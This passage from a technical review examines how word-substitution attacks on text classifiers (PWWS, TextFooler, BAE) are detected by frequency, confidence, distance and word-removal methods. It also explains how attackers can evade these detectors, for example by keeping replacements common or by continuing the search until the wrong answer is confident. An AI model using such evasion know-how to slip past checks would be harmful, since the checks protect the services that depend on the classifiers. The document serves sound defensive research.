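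The columns headed d give Cohen's d, which is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the individual values. For PWWS on IMDb, the averages differ by about 2.5 and the standard deviations are 2.3 and 2.5, so d is about 2.5 / 2.4, or 1.0. By convention, 0.5 is a moderate effect and 0.8 a large one. If the scores followed bell curves, a d of 1.0 would mean that a randomly chosen replaced word is more common than a randomly chosen replacement about 76% of the time. A d of 0.4 would mean 61%, which is not much better than chance. Even a large effect therefore leaves a lot of overlap, so nobody could reliably identify the inserted words by frequency alone.

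Mozes and colleagues also report Bayes factors, which measure how strongly the data favour a difference over no difference, and all of them exceed 10^55. With this many words, even a modest difference is enough to produce a very large Bayes factor, so these values don't indicate the size of the effect.

Some of the drop comes from replacements that never occur in the training set. The study appears to give these words a score of zero. If so, comparing the average for all replacements with the average for those seen in training gives an estimate of the unseen share. By this estimate, roughly an eighth of PWWS's replacements on IMDb and a bit over a quarter on SST-2 were unseen, as were nearly half of RANDOM's on SST-2. Removing the unseen words barely changes the results on IMDb. On SST-2, it reduces d from 0.9 to 0.4 for PWWS and from 1.2 to 0.4 for GENETIC, so unseen words account for more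 than half of the effect there.

### Random synonyms are rarer still

On IMDb, RANDOM lowered the average score from 7.6 to 3.4, which means the replacements were about 67 times rarer than the words they replaced. RoBERTa still classified 87.3% of the reviews correctly. PWWS's replacements were only 12 times rarer, but they cut accuracy to 41.0%.

The comparison between RANDOM and PRIORITIZED is even more informative, because they differ mainly in which synonym they choose. The words they replaced had the same average score, 7.6, and PRIORITIZED's replacements were slightly more common than RANDOM's (3.6 against 3.4). But accuracy after PRIORITIZED was 41.5%, less than half of what it was after RANDOM. A preference for rarer words therefore does not explain why PRIORITIZED was so effective against RoBERTa on these reviews.

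A random swap tends to lower word frequency because it replaces a word from a review with one from a thesaurus. Common words make up most of what people write, so a word picked at random from a review is usually common. A thesaurus lists each synonym once, regardless of how often people use it, and most words in any language are rare, so the replacement tends to be rarer.

Suppose five synonyms occur 1,000, 100, 50, 10 and 5 times in a collection. If someone picks one of these 1,165 occurrences at random, there is an 86% chance that it is the most common word, in which case every possible replacement is rarer. Counting the other cases too, swapping the word for a random one of the other four produces a rarer word about 95% of the time, even when no attack is involved.

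PWWS shows a smaller drop in word frequency than RANDOM partly because the words it replaces are less common to begin with, so their frequency has less room to fall. An attack that targets influential words in a film review will tend to pick words like "sweet" or "wonderful" over more frequent words with little bearing on the verdict.

The study's two older victim models, a convolutional network (CNN) and an LSTM, which reads a text word by word, are a partial exception. Both started from ready-made word embeddings but otherwise learned only from the reviews. Among replacements seen in training on IMDb, RANDOM's average score against the LSTM was 4.4, while PRIORITIZED's was 3.2. Choosing synonyms to fool the LSTM thus led to words about three times rarer than choosing them at random. For the CNN the averages were 4.4 and 3.9, and for RoBERTa both were 4.4. Pretraining may have taught RoBERTa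 the meanings of many of the rare words. Rarity probably helped attacks on the older models, so it is risky to generalise from them to pretrained ones.

### A detector that replaces rare words

A frequency gap can help detect attacks even if it doesn't explain the errors. Mozes and colleagues built a detector, frequency-guided word substitutions (FGWS), that tries to undo an attack and checks whether the victim model's prediction changes.

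1. Find every word in the text whose log frequency in the training set is below a threshold, δ.
2. For each of these words, collect its WordNet synonyms and its nearest neighbours in a set of word embeddings (six neighbours for IMDb, eight for SST-2).
3. Replace the word with the most frequent candidate, provided that the candidate is more frequent than the word itself.
4. Run the victim model on the text before and after these replacements. Let y be the label it predicted before. If its confidence in y falls by more than a second threshold, γ, flag the text as altered.

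The researchers chose δ by testing the detector on PRIORITIZED attacks against a separate validation set. They set γ so that the detector flagged at most 10% of the unaltered texts in that set.

One SST-2 passage describes "a smart sweet and playful romantic comedy", and RoBERTa labelled it positive with 99.9% confidence. PWWS replaced "smart" with "impertinent" and "sweet" with "odoriferous", after which RoBERTa labelled it negative with 56.3% confidence. FGWS put back the two original words, and RoBERTa's confidence in the negative label fell to about 0.1%, far enough for a flag. (Both replacements are synonyms in the wrong sense. A reader could reasonably doubt whether an odoriferous comedy is still getting a good review.)

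The next table shows the share of successful attacks against RoBERTa that FGWS detected. FGWS had a false positive rate of 9.3% on IMDb and 11.4% on SST-2.

| Method | Detected on IMDb | Detected on SST-2 |
|---|---|---|
| RANDOM | 83.5% | 61.3% |
| PRIORITIZED | 92.0% | 74.7% |
| GENETIC | 81.5% | 57.0% |
| PWWS | 76.4% | 65.6% |

This is good for such a simple method. DISP, an earlier detector that needs two additional BERT-based components, found only 66.2% of the PWWS texts on IMDb at almost the same false positive rate. The two methods were closer on SST-2, where DISP did slightly better on RANDOM and GENETIC. FGWS's weaker results on SST-2 may be partly because the passages are shorter, which gives it fewer words to work with.

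Using word frequency also works better than checking only for unseen words. Mozes and colleagues tried a simpler method on the two older models that replaces only unseen words, each with a random related word from the training vocabulary. When PWWS attacked the CNN on IMDb, this method's F1 score for detecting altered texts was 45.4, compared with 83.9 for FGWS. The two methods also choose replacements differently, so not all of the gain comes from including rare words that appear in the training data.

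### What a 9.3% false positive rate means in use

The F1 scores come from test sets with equal numbers of altered and unaltered texts. In such a set, if a detector flags 76.4% of the altered texts and 9.3% of the unaltered ones, 89% of its flags are correct. A website receiving ordinary reviews would presumably see far fewer altered texts, and then most flags would be wrong.

Take 10,000 reviews and suppose that 1% of them, or 100, are altered. FGWS detects about 76 of these. It also flags 9.3% of the 9,900 unaltered reviews, which is about 921. Of 997 flagged reviews, only 76 are altered, or about 8%. In general, if r is the share of altered texts, t the detection rate and f the false positive rate:

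share of flagged texts that are altered = rt / (rt + (1 − r)f)

Improving the detection rate hardly helps. Even with perfect detection, the share of flags that are right would rise only to about 10% at the same false positive rate. The false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.8% for half of the flags to be right at the original detection rate.

A stricter γ lowers the false positive rate but makes the detector miss more attacks. With γ set for false positive rates of 1% and 5%, FGWS detected between 33.6% and 90.0% of the altered IMDb reviews, depending on the attack and the setting. The lowest figure must come from the 1% setting. With that false positive rate and detection rate, about a quarter of the flags in the example above would be correct, and the detector would miss about two thirds of the attacks.

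One could instead skip the flags and classify every text after replacing its rare words. This lowered RoBERTa's accuracy on unaltered texts only slightly, by 0.2 points on IMDb and 1.8 on SST-2. On the IMDb reviews that PWWS had attacked, it raised accuracy from 41.0% to 75.4%. For a service that only needs correct labels, this seems a better use of the method than sending hundreds of unaltered reviews to a moderator.

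### When the word becomes commoner and the phrase rarer

A common word can still be unusual next to its neighbours. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Less is More*, therefore counted n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words. If φ(g) is the number of times an n-gram g occurs in the training set, the n-gram frequency of a text x with L words is the average over all of its n-grams:

Φₙ(x) = [φ(g₁) + φ(g₂) + … + φ(g_{L−n+1})] / (L − n + 1)

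They say that an altered text shows "n-gram frequency descend" if its average is lower than the original's.

In their example, an attack changed "impressed" to "stunning" in a film review expressing doubt that small children "will be impressed by this tired retread". "Stunning" is the more common word, occurring 22 times in the training set against 6 for "impressed", so a check of single words would not flag the change. But the two-word phrases around "impressed" occur once and four times, while "be stunning" and "stunning by" never occur, so the phrase count in effect detects a grammatical error.

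Lu and colleagues ran six attacks, including PWWS, TextFooler and a version of HotFlip that replaces whole words, against a CNN, an LSTM and BERT. They used 1,000 test texts from IMDb and AG News, a collection of news articles. The table gives their results averaged over all attacks, models and collections. The last column is calculated from the others, leaving out the texts whose average stayed the same.

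| Phrase length | Average falls | Stays the same | Rises | Falls, among texts whose average changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 word | 91.27% | 0.75% | 7.98% | 92% |
| 2 words | 93.51% | 2.58% | 3.92% | 96% |
| 3 words | 87.29% | 10.55% | 2.17% | 98% |
| 4 words | 72.56% | 26.24% | 1.21% | 98% |

Lu and colleagues conclude that the tendency is strongest for two-word phrases, but this depends on including texts whose average did not change. Most four-word phrases in a new text never occur in the training set, so replacing one of their words often leaves the count at zero. When the average does change, it almost always falls, and it falls more reliably for longer phrases. One would expect the same from nearly any edit, because people repeat some phrases often and a new word breaks them up.

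The study doesn't report the same shares for random swaps, so we can't tell how much of the 91.27% or 93.51% is due to the attacks. A single random swap in the made-up group of five synonyms above gave 95%. That isn't an estimate for real text, but it shows that a figure above 90% could easily arise without an attack. Lu and colleagues come close to this point when they explain why longer phrases are less useful for training. They write that as n grows, most substitutions lower the frequency, and selecting for a lower frequency becomes much like selecting at random.

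Another problem with averaging raw counts is that a few very common words can decide the result. Suppose an attack replaces a word that occurs 10,000 times with one that occurs 5,000 times, and a word that occurs 5 times with one that occurs 500 times. The total falls by 4,505, so the text counts as rarer, even though one word became only half as common and the other a hundred times more common. Averaging logarithms, as Mozes and colleagues did, would give the opposite result. Words the attack leaves alone cancel out in a comparison of the two texts, so the most common words among those replaced and their replacements usually determine whether the average rises or falls.

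Two of the study's other experiments are better evidence that frequency itself matters. In one, Lu and colleagues used random substitutions to make two versions of each IMDb test text, one with lower phrase frequency and one with higher. The models did about as well on the higher-frequency versions as on the originals, but worse on the lower-frequency ones. Lu and colleagues did not search for damaging words in this experiment, though the lower-frequency versions may also have changed the meaning more often.

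Lu and colleagues also trained models to withstand attacks by exposing them to mixtures of synonyms. The usual method uses the model's gradients to find the mixtures that cause the largest errors. They instead favoured mixtures that produced rare two-word phrases, and this worked about equally well. Averaged over three attacks and three models, accuracy under attack on IMDb was 69.3% with phrase frequency, 68.2% with gradients and 10.7% with ordinary training. The corresponding figures on AG News were 85.5%, 86.1% and 59.1%. The comparison doesn't include a model trained on random mixtures, which might have provided much of the benefit too.

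### Writers with unusual words and attackers with ordinary ones

FGWS flags a text only if replacing its rare words lowers the victim model's confidence. But names and technical terms are hard to replace well, and a bad replacement can change the prediction. In an unaltered SST-2 passage about a skateboarding video, FGWS changed "tony hawk" to "kevin pitch" and "shore techno" to "sea music". RoBERTa's prediction switched from negative to positive, and FGWS wrongly flagged the passage. In an IMDb review of a concert DVD, it changed "munich" to "germany" and "wholeheartedly" to "disagree", which produced the phrase "disagree recommend".

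Specialist vocabulary and dialect words could cause the same problem, because a word may be rare in the training set but normal for the writer. Mozes and colleagues do not break down their false positives by subject or kind of writer, and an average can hide large differences. If the false positive rate were 40% for 5% of reviewers and 7.7% for everyone else, the overall rate would still be 9.3%.

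Attackers can avoid rare words. In one IMDb review, GENETIC replaced "the same old killings" with "the same ancient killings", and RoBERTa's prediction changed from negative to positive. "Ancient" is about 20 times rarer than "old" in the training set, but its frequency was still above FGWS's threshold, so the detector made no substitutions and missed the attack.

Mozes and colleagues also tried restricting the attacks to replacements as frequent as the original words. This made the attacks substantially less effective because they had fewer candidates, but the researchers describe the experiment as preliminary and give no figures. An attacker would only need to keep every replacement's frequency above δ, which rules out far fewer words.

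*RTD-Guard* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a more recent test of FGWS against other attacks, although the victim model is still BERT. The table shows the share of altered texts that FGWS detected when it flagged 10% of the unaltered ones. "Adjusted TextFooler" is a version of TextFooler with stricter limits on its substitutions.

| Attack | AG News | IMDb | Yelp restaurant reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
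| PWWS | 91.0% | 88.2% | 88.9% |
| TextFooler | 82.4% | 84.6% | 84.7% |
| BAE | 65.0% | 62.1% | 62.4% |
| Adjusted TextFooler | 64.1% | 72.6% | 79.7% |

FGWS does best against PWWS, which takes its replacement words from a thesaurus. On two of the three collections, FGWS does worst against BAE, which has BERT fill in a blank. BERT tends to suggest words that people often use in that position, and these are less likely to be rare. So the results depend heavily on where the replacements come from, as one would expect from the random-synonym baseline.

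Zhu and colleagues' detector looks for words that don't fit their context. A network trained to spot replaced words picks out the five most suspicious ones, and the detector hides them and checks whether the victim model's confidence changes. Against BAE on AG News, it detected 98.1% of altered texts, while FGWS detected 65.0%. These attacks can therefore often be detected without measuring how rare the words are. But if 1% of texts were altered and the false positive rate were 10%, only about 9% of the texts this detector flagged would be altered, hardly more than for FGWS.

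FGWS largely does not cover misspellings, because a thesaurus is unlikely to contain a string like "mooP". *Exploring Gradient-Guided Masked Language Model to Detect Textual Adversarial Attacks* (2025) likewise describes FGWS as suitable only for attacks that replace whole words.

### Rare words and newer language models

No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have tested FGWS or n-gram counts on attacks against a current large language model. Several studies have measured how such models handle rare words in non-adversarial text, which gives some evidence on whether rarity alone could cause errors.

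White and Arase (2026), in *FreqBLiMP*, gave models pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical point, such as "Victoria finds this book" and "Victoria finds these book". A model passes if it assigns the correct sentence the higher probability. They generated 67,000 pairs with common words and as many with very rare ones, using outside estimates of word frequency to choose the words. The median word in the rare set was about 160 times rarer than the median word in the common set. The rarer words made the sentences much less probable to the models, but the accuracy of seven models from the Llama-3.1, Qwen2.5, Gemma-4 and Mistral families fell by only 0.6 to 2.6 percentage points.

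That is a small loss for such a large change in frequency, and it agrees with RoBERTa's fairly good results on random synonyms. But the average looks good partly because it includes tests that require little knowledge of what the words mean. One such test is matching "this" or "these" to a noun, where White and Arase found that accuracy stayed the same or even improved. Accuracy fell more where the answer depends on a particular word, for example on whether a verb can take an object. Judging a film review from its adjectives probably depends on particular words too. *LongTail-Swap* (2025), a benchmark that tests knowledge of rare words more directly and counts them in the models' own training text, reports a sharp decline in performance from frequent to rare words.

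Reworded maths problems showed a larger effect than White and Arase's grammar test. In *Adam's Law*, Lu, Z.L. and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o-mini paraphrase school maths problems with common and with uncommon words. They kept 738 pairs after three annotators confirmed that the meaning was the same. They ranked the paraphrases by the geometric mean of the word frequencies, which is equivalent to averaging their logarithms and keeps a few very common words from determining the result.

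| Model | Rare wording | Common wording |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 63.55% | 71.54% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 60.70% | 68.70% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 80.49% | 88.75% |

A loss of about 8 points from rewording alone is substantial, but the paraphrasing instructions asked for "less common, more complex words" in one version and "more common, simpler words" in the other, so rarity and complexity changed together. *Adam's Law* also reports that whenever a model solved the rare version, it solved the common one too. That is surprisingly consistent, since a model usually gains a few correct answers and loses a few others when questions are reworded. A random-synonym condition would help here as well, ideally alongside a set of complex sentences made of common words.

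## How far confidence falls and how far the text moves from the training data

Confidence and the usual measures of distance from the training data both depend on the victim model, unlike word rarity, which researchers can count without running the model. The same altered text can therefore be detected on one classifier and missed on another. Both signals expose many attacks on small classifiers, partly because attacks usually stop as soon as the classifier gives a wrong answer. Detection rates often fall sharply when an attack keeps searching past that point.

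### Two quantities called a confidence drop

In the example from Mozes and colleagues in which PWWS made a "smart sweet" comedy "impertinent" and "odoriferous", RoBERTa went from 99.9% positive to 56.3% negative. Its confidence fell by either of two amounts:

- The top probability fell from 99.9% to 56.3%, or by 43.6 points. This is the confidence drop in the usual sense.
- The probability of the true class, positive, fell from 99.9% to 43.7%, or by 56.2 points.

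With two classes, let p be the confidence in the right answer before the attack and q the confidence in the wrong answer afterwards. Then:

top-probability drop = p − q

true-class drop = p − (1 − q) = p + q − 1

As q rises, the top-probability drop shrinks and the true-class drop grows. If RoBERTa had called the altered review negative with 95% confidence, the top-probability drop would have been 4.9 points and the true-class drop 94.9 points. An average "confidence drop" of 5 points could therefore come from very strong attacks, and a reader can't tell without knowing which probability the researchers subtracted.

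With more than two classes, the change in the top probability doesn't determine how far the right answer's probability fell. In the earlier example of "publishing" and "publication", a four-class news classifier went from 91.26% confidence in the right answer to 33.81% in a wrong one, so the top probability fell by 57.45 points. The right answer could have kept anything from 0% to just under 33.81%, so its probability fell by somewhere between 57.45 and 91.26 points. The same uncertainty applies to the average confidence changes in the relation-extraction study, which had up to 80 classes.

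Both figures also depend on how confident the classifier was before the attack. *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (2018) shows a film review that the classifier rated 78% positive, then 59.9% negative after the attack changed "quite honestly" to "utterly frankly" and "probably" to "presumably". The top probability fell by 18.1 points, less than half as much as in the comedy example, although the two classifiers ended up about equally unsure.

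Part of the drop in the true class's probability follows from the definition of success. In a two-class task, any attack that flips a 99.9% prediction must lower that probability by at least 49.9 percentage points. *Breaking BERT* counts an attack on a negative tweet as successful if the label changes *or* if the probability of "negative" falls below a threshold. With a threshold of 80%, a tweet that slipped from 81% to 79% negative would count, so finding that successful attacks lower confidence would be circular.

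### What happens when the search goes on

A typical attack stops as soon as the label changes, so the two leading classes tend to have similar probabilities on the altered text. Yin, Li and colleagues (2022) suspected in *ADDMU* that detectors were detecting this side effect. They found that the altered texts a leading detector caught had a small gap between the top two probabilities, while those it missed had a large one.

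They then continued the attacks until the wrong answer reached a probability of 90% for three of the collections and 70% for SNLI, in which the model judges how one sentence relates to another. They chose these levels so that average confidence was about equal on altered and unaltered texts. The table shows how many altered texts a plain confidence check detected on BERT when it flagged 10% of the unaltered ones.

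| Attack | Stops when | SST-2 | AG News | Yelp | SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | the label changes | 64.0% | 95.2% | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| TextFooler | the wrong answer is confident | 31.2% | 82.0% | 66.0% | 26.8% |
| BAE | the label changes | 45.1% | 96.0% | 68.3% | 41.4% |
| BAE | the wrong answer is confident | 12.8% | 79.2% | 69.1% | 18.3% |

On SST-2 and SNLI, the longer search cut detection by half or more. For BAE on SST-2, the check was hardly better than flagging 10% of texts at random. On Yelp, the longer search made little difference. A likely reason is that BERT is nearly always well over 90% confident about an ordinary restaurant review, so a wrong answer with 90% confidence still stands out. Matching the average confidence doesn't prevent this, because a few very unsure predictions can pull down the average for ordinary texts.

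Two other detectors did better than random guessing on the high-confidence texts from SST-2 and Yelp, although Yin and colleagues describe them as worse because their F1 scores fell below 50. A coin flip scores 50 by flagging half of all unaltered texts, but these detectors could flag only 10%. A random detector under the same limit would score about 17, and both detectors scored well above that on both datasets.

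The longer search also seems to lower the quality of the text only slightly. On SST-2, readers scored meaning preservation at 3.96 out of 5 for the ordinary attacks and 3.90 for the longer ones, and grammar errors hardly increased. This comparison used 50 examples from each of three attacks and required both versions of each text, so it excludes any text on which the longer search failed. The greedy search described earlier replaced many more words as it pushed BERT further from the right answer, which suggests that quality can fall further.

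Detectors miss some altered texts because the classifier's new answer is right. Yin and colleagues had crowd workers relabel altered reviews and compared the reviews their own detector caught with the ones it missed.

| Collection and attack | Sentiment changed, among detected texts | Sentiment changed, among missed texts |
|---|---|---|
| SST-2, TextFooler | 12.9% | 36.0% |
| SST-2, BAE | 13.6% | 59.7% |
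| Yelp, TextFooler | 21.1% | 41.1% |
| Yelp, BAE | 22.9% | 42.5% |

In one missed example, BAE changed "a bright sheen" to "a bad sheen". A classifier should become confident that the new phrase is negative. A small confidence drop can therefore mean either that an attack exposed a serious weakness or that it changed the meaning, and only human labels can distinguish the two.

### Measuring distance with the training data's own spread

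Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *DA3*, measured altered texts in two ways. One is the maximum softmax probability, max P(y | x) over all classes y. Softmax is the step that converts a classifier's raw scores, known as logits, into probabilities that add up to one, so this is just another name for confidence. The other is the Mahalanobis distance:

MD(x) = √[(x − μ) Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)ᵀ]

Here x is the list of numbers the victim model uses to represent the text, and μ is the average of these lists over the training set. Σ is their covariance matrix, which records how much each number varies and how the numbers vary together. The formula subtracts μ from x and rescales the difference using the inverse of Σ, so a deviation counts for less in directions where the training texts vary a lot.

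Suppose a model represents each text with only two numbers, each with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the two have a correlation of 0.9. The points (1, 1) and (1, −1) are both at a straight-line distance of 1.41 from the average. But the Mahalanobis distance is 1.03 for (1, 1) and 4.47 for (1, −1), because the two numbers usually rise together, and in (1, −1) one is high while the other is low.

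A real model uses hundreds of numbers to represent a text. With 768 numbers, Σ has 295,296 separate entries to estimate, so a small training set gives a noisy result. The reference distribution is the task training set as the victim model represents it, so an unseen word may not increase the distance if the model represents it much like a familiar one, while a common word can increase it a lot.

Wang and colleagues plotted BERT's confidence and the distance from the training data for texts that BERT-Attack had altered to fool BERT. Confidence was above 90% for most unaltered texts on SST-2 and on MRPC, a task of judging whether two sentences mean the same thing. It was below 60% for most altered MRPC texts. The distances of altered and unaltered texts differed clearly on SST-2 but less so on MRPC.

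But distance is not fully independent of confidence as evidence. Yin and colleagues tested one detector that uses distances to training texts and another that estimates how densely training texts surround a given text. When TextFooler kept searching until the classifier was highly confident, detection on SST-2 fell from 64.0% to 20.7% for the distance method and from 62.9% to 31.9% for the density method. The distance method lost more than the plain confidence check, and the density method lost about as much as that check. Yin and colleagues suggest that such methods may largely approximate the classifier's probabilities, which is plausible when the methods use representations from near the classifier's output.

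### Counting only the attacks that a detector misses

Wang and colleagues combine success and detection in one figure, the non-detectable attack success rate. For a detector k:

NASR_k = 1 − (failed attacks + successful attacks that k flags) / attempted attacks

TextFooler succeeds in 9,516 of every 10,000 attempts against BERT on SST-2. The confidence check flags 4,169 of these successes, which leaves 5,347 unflagged, or 53.47% of all attempts. The distance check flags only 322 of the successes.

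The next table gives more of their results. A2T is another word-level attack. CoLA is a test of whether a sentence is grammatically acceptable, and RTE is a test of whether one sentence follows from another.

| Collection | Victim model | Attack | Success rate | Success that escapes the confidence check | Success that escapes the distance check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | BERT | TextFooler | 95.16% | 53.47% | 91.94% |
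| SST-2 | BERT | A2T | 40.32% | 20.72% | 11.79% |
| SST-2 | RoBERTa | A2T | 36.59% | 26.10% | 35.73% |
| CoLA | BERT | TextFooler | 97.64% | 95.63% | 94.92% |
| RTE | BERT | TextFooler | 98.01% | 68.66% | 79.60% |
| MRPC | BERT | TextFooler | 96.65% | 58.38% | 91.62% |
| MRPC | RoBERTa | TextFooler | 94.62% | 35.48% | 94.62% |

The confidence and distance checks can differ widely in how much they remove. For TextFooler against RoBERTa on MRPC, the confidence check removes 59 points and the distance check removes none. For A2T against BERT on SST-2, the distance check removes more than the confidence check. It catches 71% of A2T's successes against BERT but only 2% of those against RoBERTa. A2T produces different texts for each victim model, so this doesn't compare the models on identical texts, but it does show that any claim that an attack's output is "far from the training data" needs to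 specify the model.

On CoLA, the confidence check removes only about 2 points. This may be because replacing a word can easily make a sentence ungrammatical, in which case a confident "unacceptable" is the right answer. Alternatively, BERT may be unsure about enough CoLA training sentences to push the cut-off very low. Human relabelling would help to decide between these explanations.

Attacks can also rank differently when only those that escape the confidence check count as successes. Against BERT on SST-2, DeepWordBug, which introduces misspellings, succeeds less often than TextFooler (81.89% versus 95.16%), but more of its attempts both succeed and escape the check (57.57% versus 53.47%).

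A defender could run both checks together, but the separate figures give only a range for the combined result. For TextFooler against BERT on RTE, the confidence check removes 29.35 points and the distance check 18.41. If the distance check flags only texts that the confidence check also flags, 68.66% of attempts still succeed undetected. If the two checks never flag the same text, 50.25% do.

Another, more basic weakness is that the score counts texts whose meaning has changed as undetected successes. Yin and colleagues' relabelling suggests that such texts are especially likely to escape detection, so an attack could raise its score by changing "bright" to "bad" more often.

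### Thresholds from training texts

Wang and colleagues set each cut-off on the training data, at what they call a "99% False Positive Rate". They presumably mean the 99th percentile, which puts 1% of training texts beyond the cut-off, because a literal 99% false positive rate would flag almost every training text and hardly any attack could escape detection.

The false positive rate on new texts will probably be higher than 1%. A classifier tends to be more confident about texts it has trained on, which raises the confidence cut-off. BERT also misclassifies 7.57% of the SST-2 test texts. If a third of these mistakes fell below the cut-off, they alone would cause a false positive rate of 2.5%. A strict cut-off lowers the non-detectable success rate, and the formula doesn't penalise the extra false alarms. Yin and colleagues avoid this problem by fixing the rate on unaltered test texts.

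The size of a confidence drop also depends on calibration, meaning how well confidence matches accuracy. A calibrated classifier is right about 80% of the time when its confidence is 80%. Engineers often correct an overconfident classifier by dividing its logits by a number called the temperature before applying softmax.

An example from Mosca, Rando-Ramirez and colleagues (2022), in *That Is a Suspicious Reaction!*, shows how much this matters. A classifier gave a review that called a film "the worst trash" a logit of 3.44 for negative and −3.46 for positive. After an attack changed "worst" to "tough" and "sick joke" to "silly joke", the logits were −1.85 and 2.17. With two classes, confidence depends only on the gap between the logits:

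confidence = 1 / (1 + e^(−gap / temperature))

| Temperature | Original (gap 6.90) | Altered (gap 4.02) | Top-probability drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9% | 98.2% | 1.7 points |
| 2 | 96.9% | 88.2% | 8.7 points |

The texts and predicted labels are the same in both rows, but the drop is five times as large in the second. Comparing average drops between two models therefore makes little sense unless both are calibrated. Detection rates at a fixed false positive rate are safer to compare. In a two-class task, changing the temperature doesn't change how the texts rank by confidence, so a cut-off at a given percentile flags the same texts.

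The altered review is also an exception to the stopping-rule effect. Stopping at the first wrong answer makes low confidence likely but doesn't guarantee it, because a single replacement can move a text well past the decision boundary.

Attackers can also design text to pass a fixed cut-off. In some of Yin and colleagues' tests, requiring the attack to reach a higher confidence halved detection. Wang and colleagues' own attack, which takes confidence and distance into account, had mixed results. Against BERT on MRPC, 74.86% of its attempts succeeded and escaped the confidence check, compared with 58.38% for TextFooler. On SST-2 the figures were nearly equal, at 54.22% and 53.47%, and DeepWordBug did better than both without considering confidence. Detection rates against older attacks therefore don't reliably predict how well a check will work once attackers know about it, though evading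 it isn't always easy.

### Altered texts and unfamiliar subjects

A film-review classifier may have low confidence on an unaltered news article as well as on an adversarially altered review. The classifier's operator would want to treat the two differently, perhaps by undoing the substitutions in the review and declining to classify the article. Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Understanding, Detecting, and Separating Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Samples in Text Classification*, looked for signals that distinguish the two cases.

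They trained classifiers on IMDb, SST-2 or AG News and used the other datasets, plus Yelp, as unfamiliar texts. They altered texts with TextFooler, PWWS, BAE and a stricter version of TextFooler. Most comparisons used 500 each of ordinary, unfamiliar and altered texts.

Comparing vocabulary with the training set didn't work reliably. The attacks replaced fewer than a quarter of the words, so altered texts had much the same word profile as ordinary ones. Some unfamiliar collections matched the training set more closely than the test texts from the same dataset did.

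The model's internal layers were more useful. Chiang and Lee scored how typical a text's representation was at each of the twelve layers in BERT and RoBERTa. Up to a constant, their score is minus half the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class average. Unfamiliar texts stood out from the first layer, while altered texts looked normal through the early layers and became clearly abnormal only in about the last three. This makes sense because an altered film review is still recognisably a film review, and the abnormality appears where the model turns its representation into a classification.

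Confidence, by contrast, was usually close to 100% on ordinary texts and much more variable on altered ones. On unfamiliar texts it could be low or high, depending on the collections. Low confidence was therefore a good sign of an attack only after something else had ruled out an unfamiliar subject.

Chiang and Lee built a two-stage detector from these findings:

1. Score the text at the second layer and set it aside as unfamiliar if the score is too low.
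2. For the rest, flag the text as altered if the classifier's confidence is too low.

The results are AUROC values. AUROC is the chance that a random text from one group scores higher than a random text from the other, and guessing gives 0.5. The first stage scored between 0.86 and 1.00. The second ranged from 0.75, for BAE attacks on SST-2, to 0.98, for TextFooler and PWWS attacks on IMDb.

The scores for the second stage assume that the first has removed every unfamiliar text. The first stage has an AUROC of 0.86, so some would get through, and the detector could then flag an honest writer's text as tampered with. Whole collections of text are also fairly easy to tell apart, since they differ in length and style as well as subject. A film review full of technical terms would be a harder test. The second stage only checks confidence, so it has the same weakness against attacks that keep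 searching until the model's answer is confident.

### Removing words and watching the scores

Mosca and colleagues don't ask how confident the classifier is but how much its answer depends on individual words. Let y* be the label it predicts for the full text. For each word xᵢ, they replace the word with a marker for an unknown word and calculate:

WDR(xᵢ) = logit of y* without xᵢ − highest logit of any other label without xᵢ

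WDR stands for word-level differential reaction. A negative value means that removing the word changes the prediction. For the "worst trash" review, the values were:

| Word removed | Original review | Altered review |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.89 | 4.02 |
| "worst" / "tough" | 3.43 | −3.64 |
| "sick" / "silly" | 6.76 | −2.75 |
| "absolutely" | 6.86 | 0.79 |
| "realized" | 6.89 | 2.43 |

Removing either inserted word from the altered review restores the negative label, while the original review is still classified as negative even without "worst". Removing "absolutely", which appears in both versions, hardly affects the prediction for the original review but moves the prediction for the altered one most of the way to the decision boundary.

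The detector sorts these values and passes them to a separate classifier trained on equal numbers of altered and unaltered texts. Mosca and colleagues trained one version on 3,000 texts, using PWWS attacks on IMDb reviews against DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. They then tested it in other settings without retraining. The table compares its F1 scores with those of the frequency-guided detector, FGWS.

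| Victim model, collection | Attack | Word removal | FGWS |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT, IMDb | PWWS | 92.1 | 89.5 |
| DistilBERT, IMDb | TextFooler | 94.2 | 86.0 |
| DistilBERT, IMDb | BAE | 88.0 | 65.6 |
| DistilBERT, AG News | BAE | 81.0 | 55.8 |
| DistilBERT, short film reviews | PWWS | 74.1 | 78.9 |
| BERT, Yelp | PWWS | 89.4 | 91.2 |

Word removal has its largest advantage against BAE, whose replacements are often too common for FGWS to detect. It is weaker on short texts. In a one-sentence review, one of the writer's own adjectives may decide the label, and removing it changes the prediction just as removing an inserted word would. The reported scores imply that this version flagged roughly 36% of the unaltered short reviews.

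The authors also suggest lowering the detector's decision threshold when a missed attack would be disastrous. Lowering it from 0.5 to 0.15 raised detection from 95.2% to 98.4% and, by their figures, reduced precision by less than two points. But those precision figures seem to average the precision for altered and unaltered texts. The false positive rate rose from 10.5% to 17.7%. If 1% of incoming texts were altered, the share of flagged texts that were actually altered would fall from about 8% to 5%.

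Word removal may also work partly because of the stopping rule. If an attack stops just past the boundary, undoing one replacement will often bring the text back across it. If the attack continued, or spread its effect over many words, removing any single word might have little effect. Mosca and colleagues recognise that an attack could spread its effect in this way, and they leave tests against attackers who adapt to the detector for future work.

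Yin and colleagues' detector, ADDMU, hides many words at once. For most tasks it makes 100 copies of the text with between 10% and 40% of the tokens hidden at random, and averages how much probability the predicted label lacks:

data uncertainty = average over the copies of (1 − probability of the predicted label)

ADDMU combines this with the variation in the model's output when parts of the network are randomly switched off. When TextFooler kept searching until the model's confidence was high on SST-2, ADDMU's detection rate fell only from 67.1% to 62.0%, while the plain confidence check fell from 64.0% to 31.2%. So a prediction can have a high probability and still be fragile. ADDMU's detection rate fell more on SNLI, from 68.9% to 53.6%.

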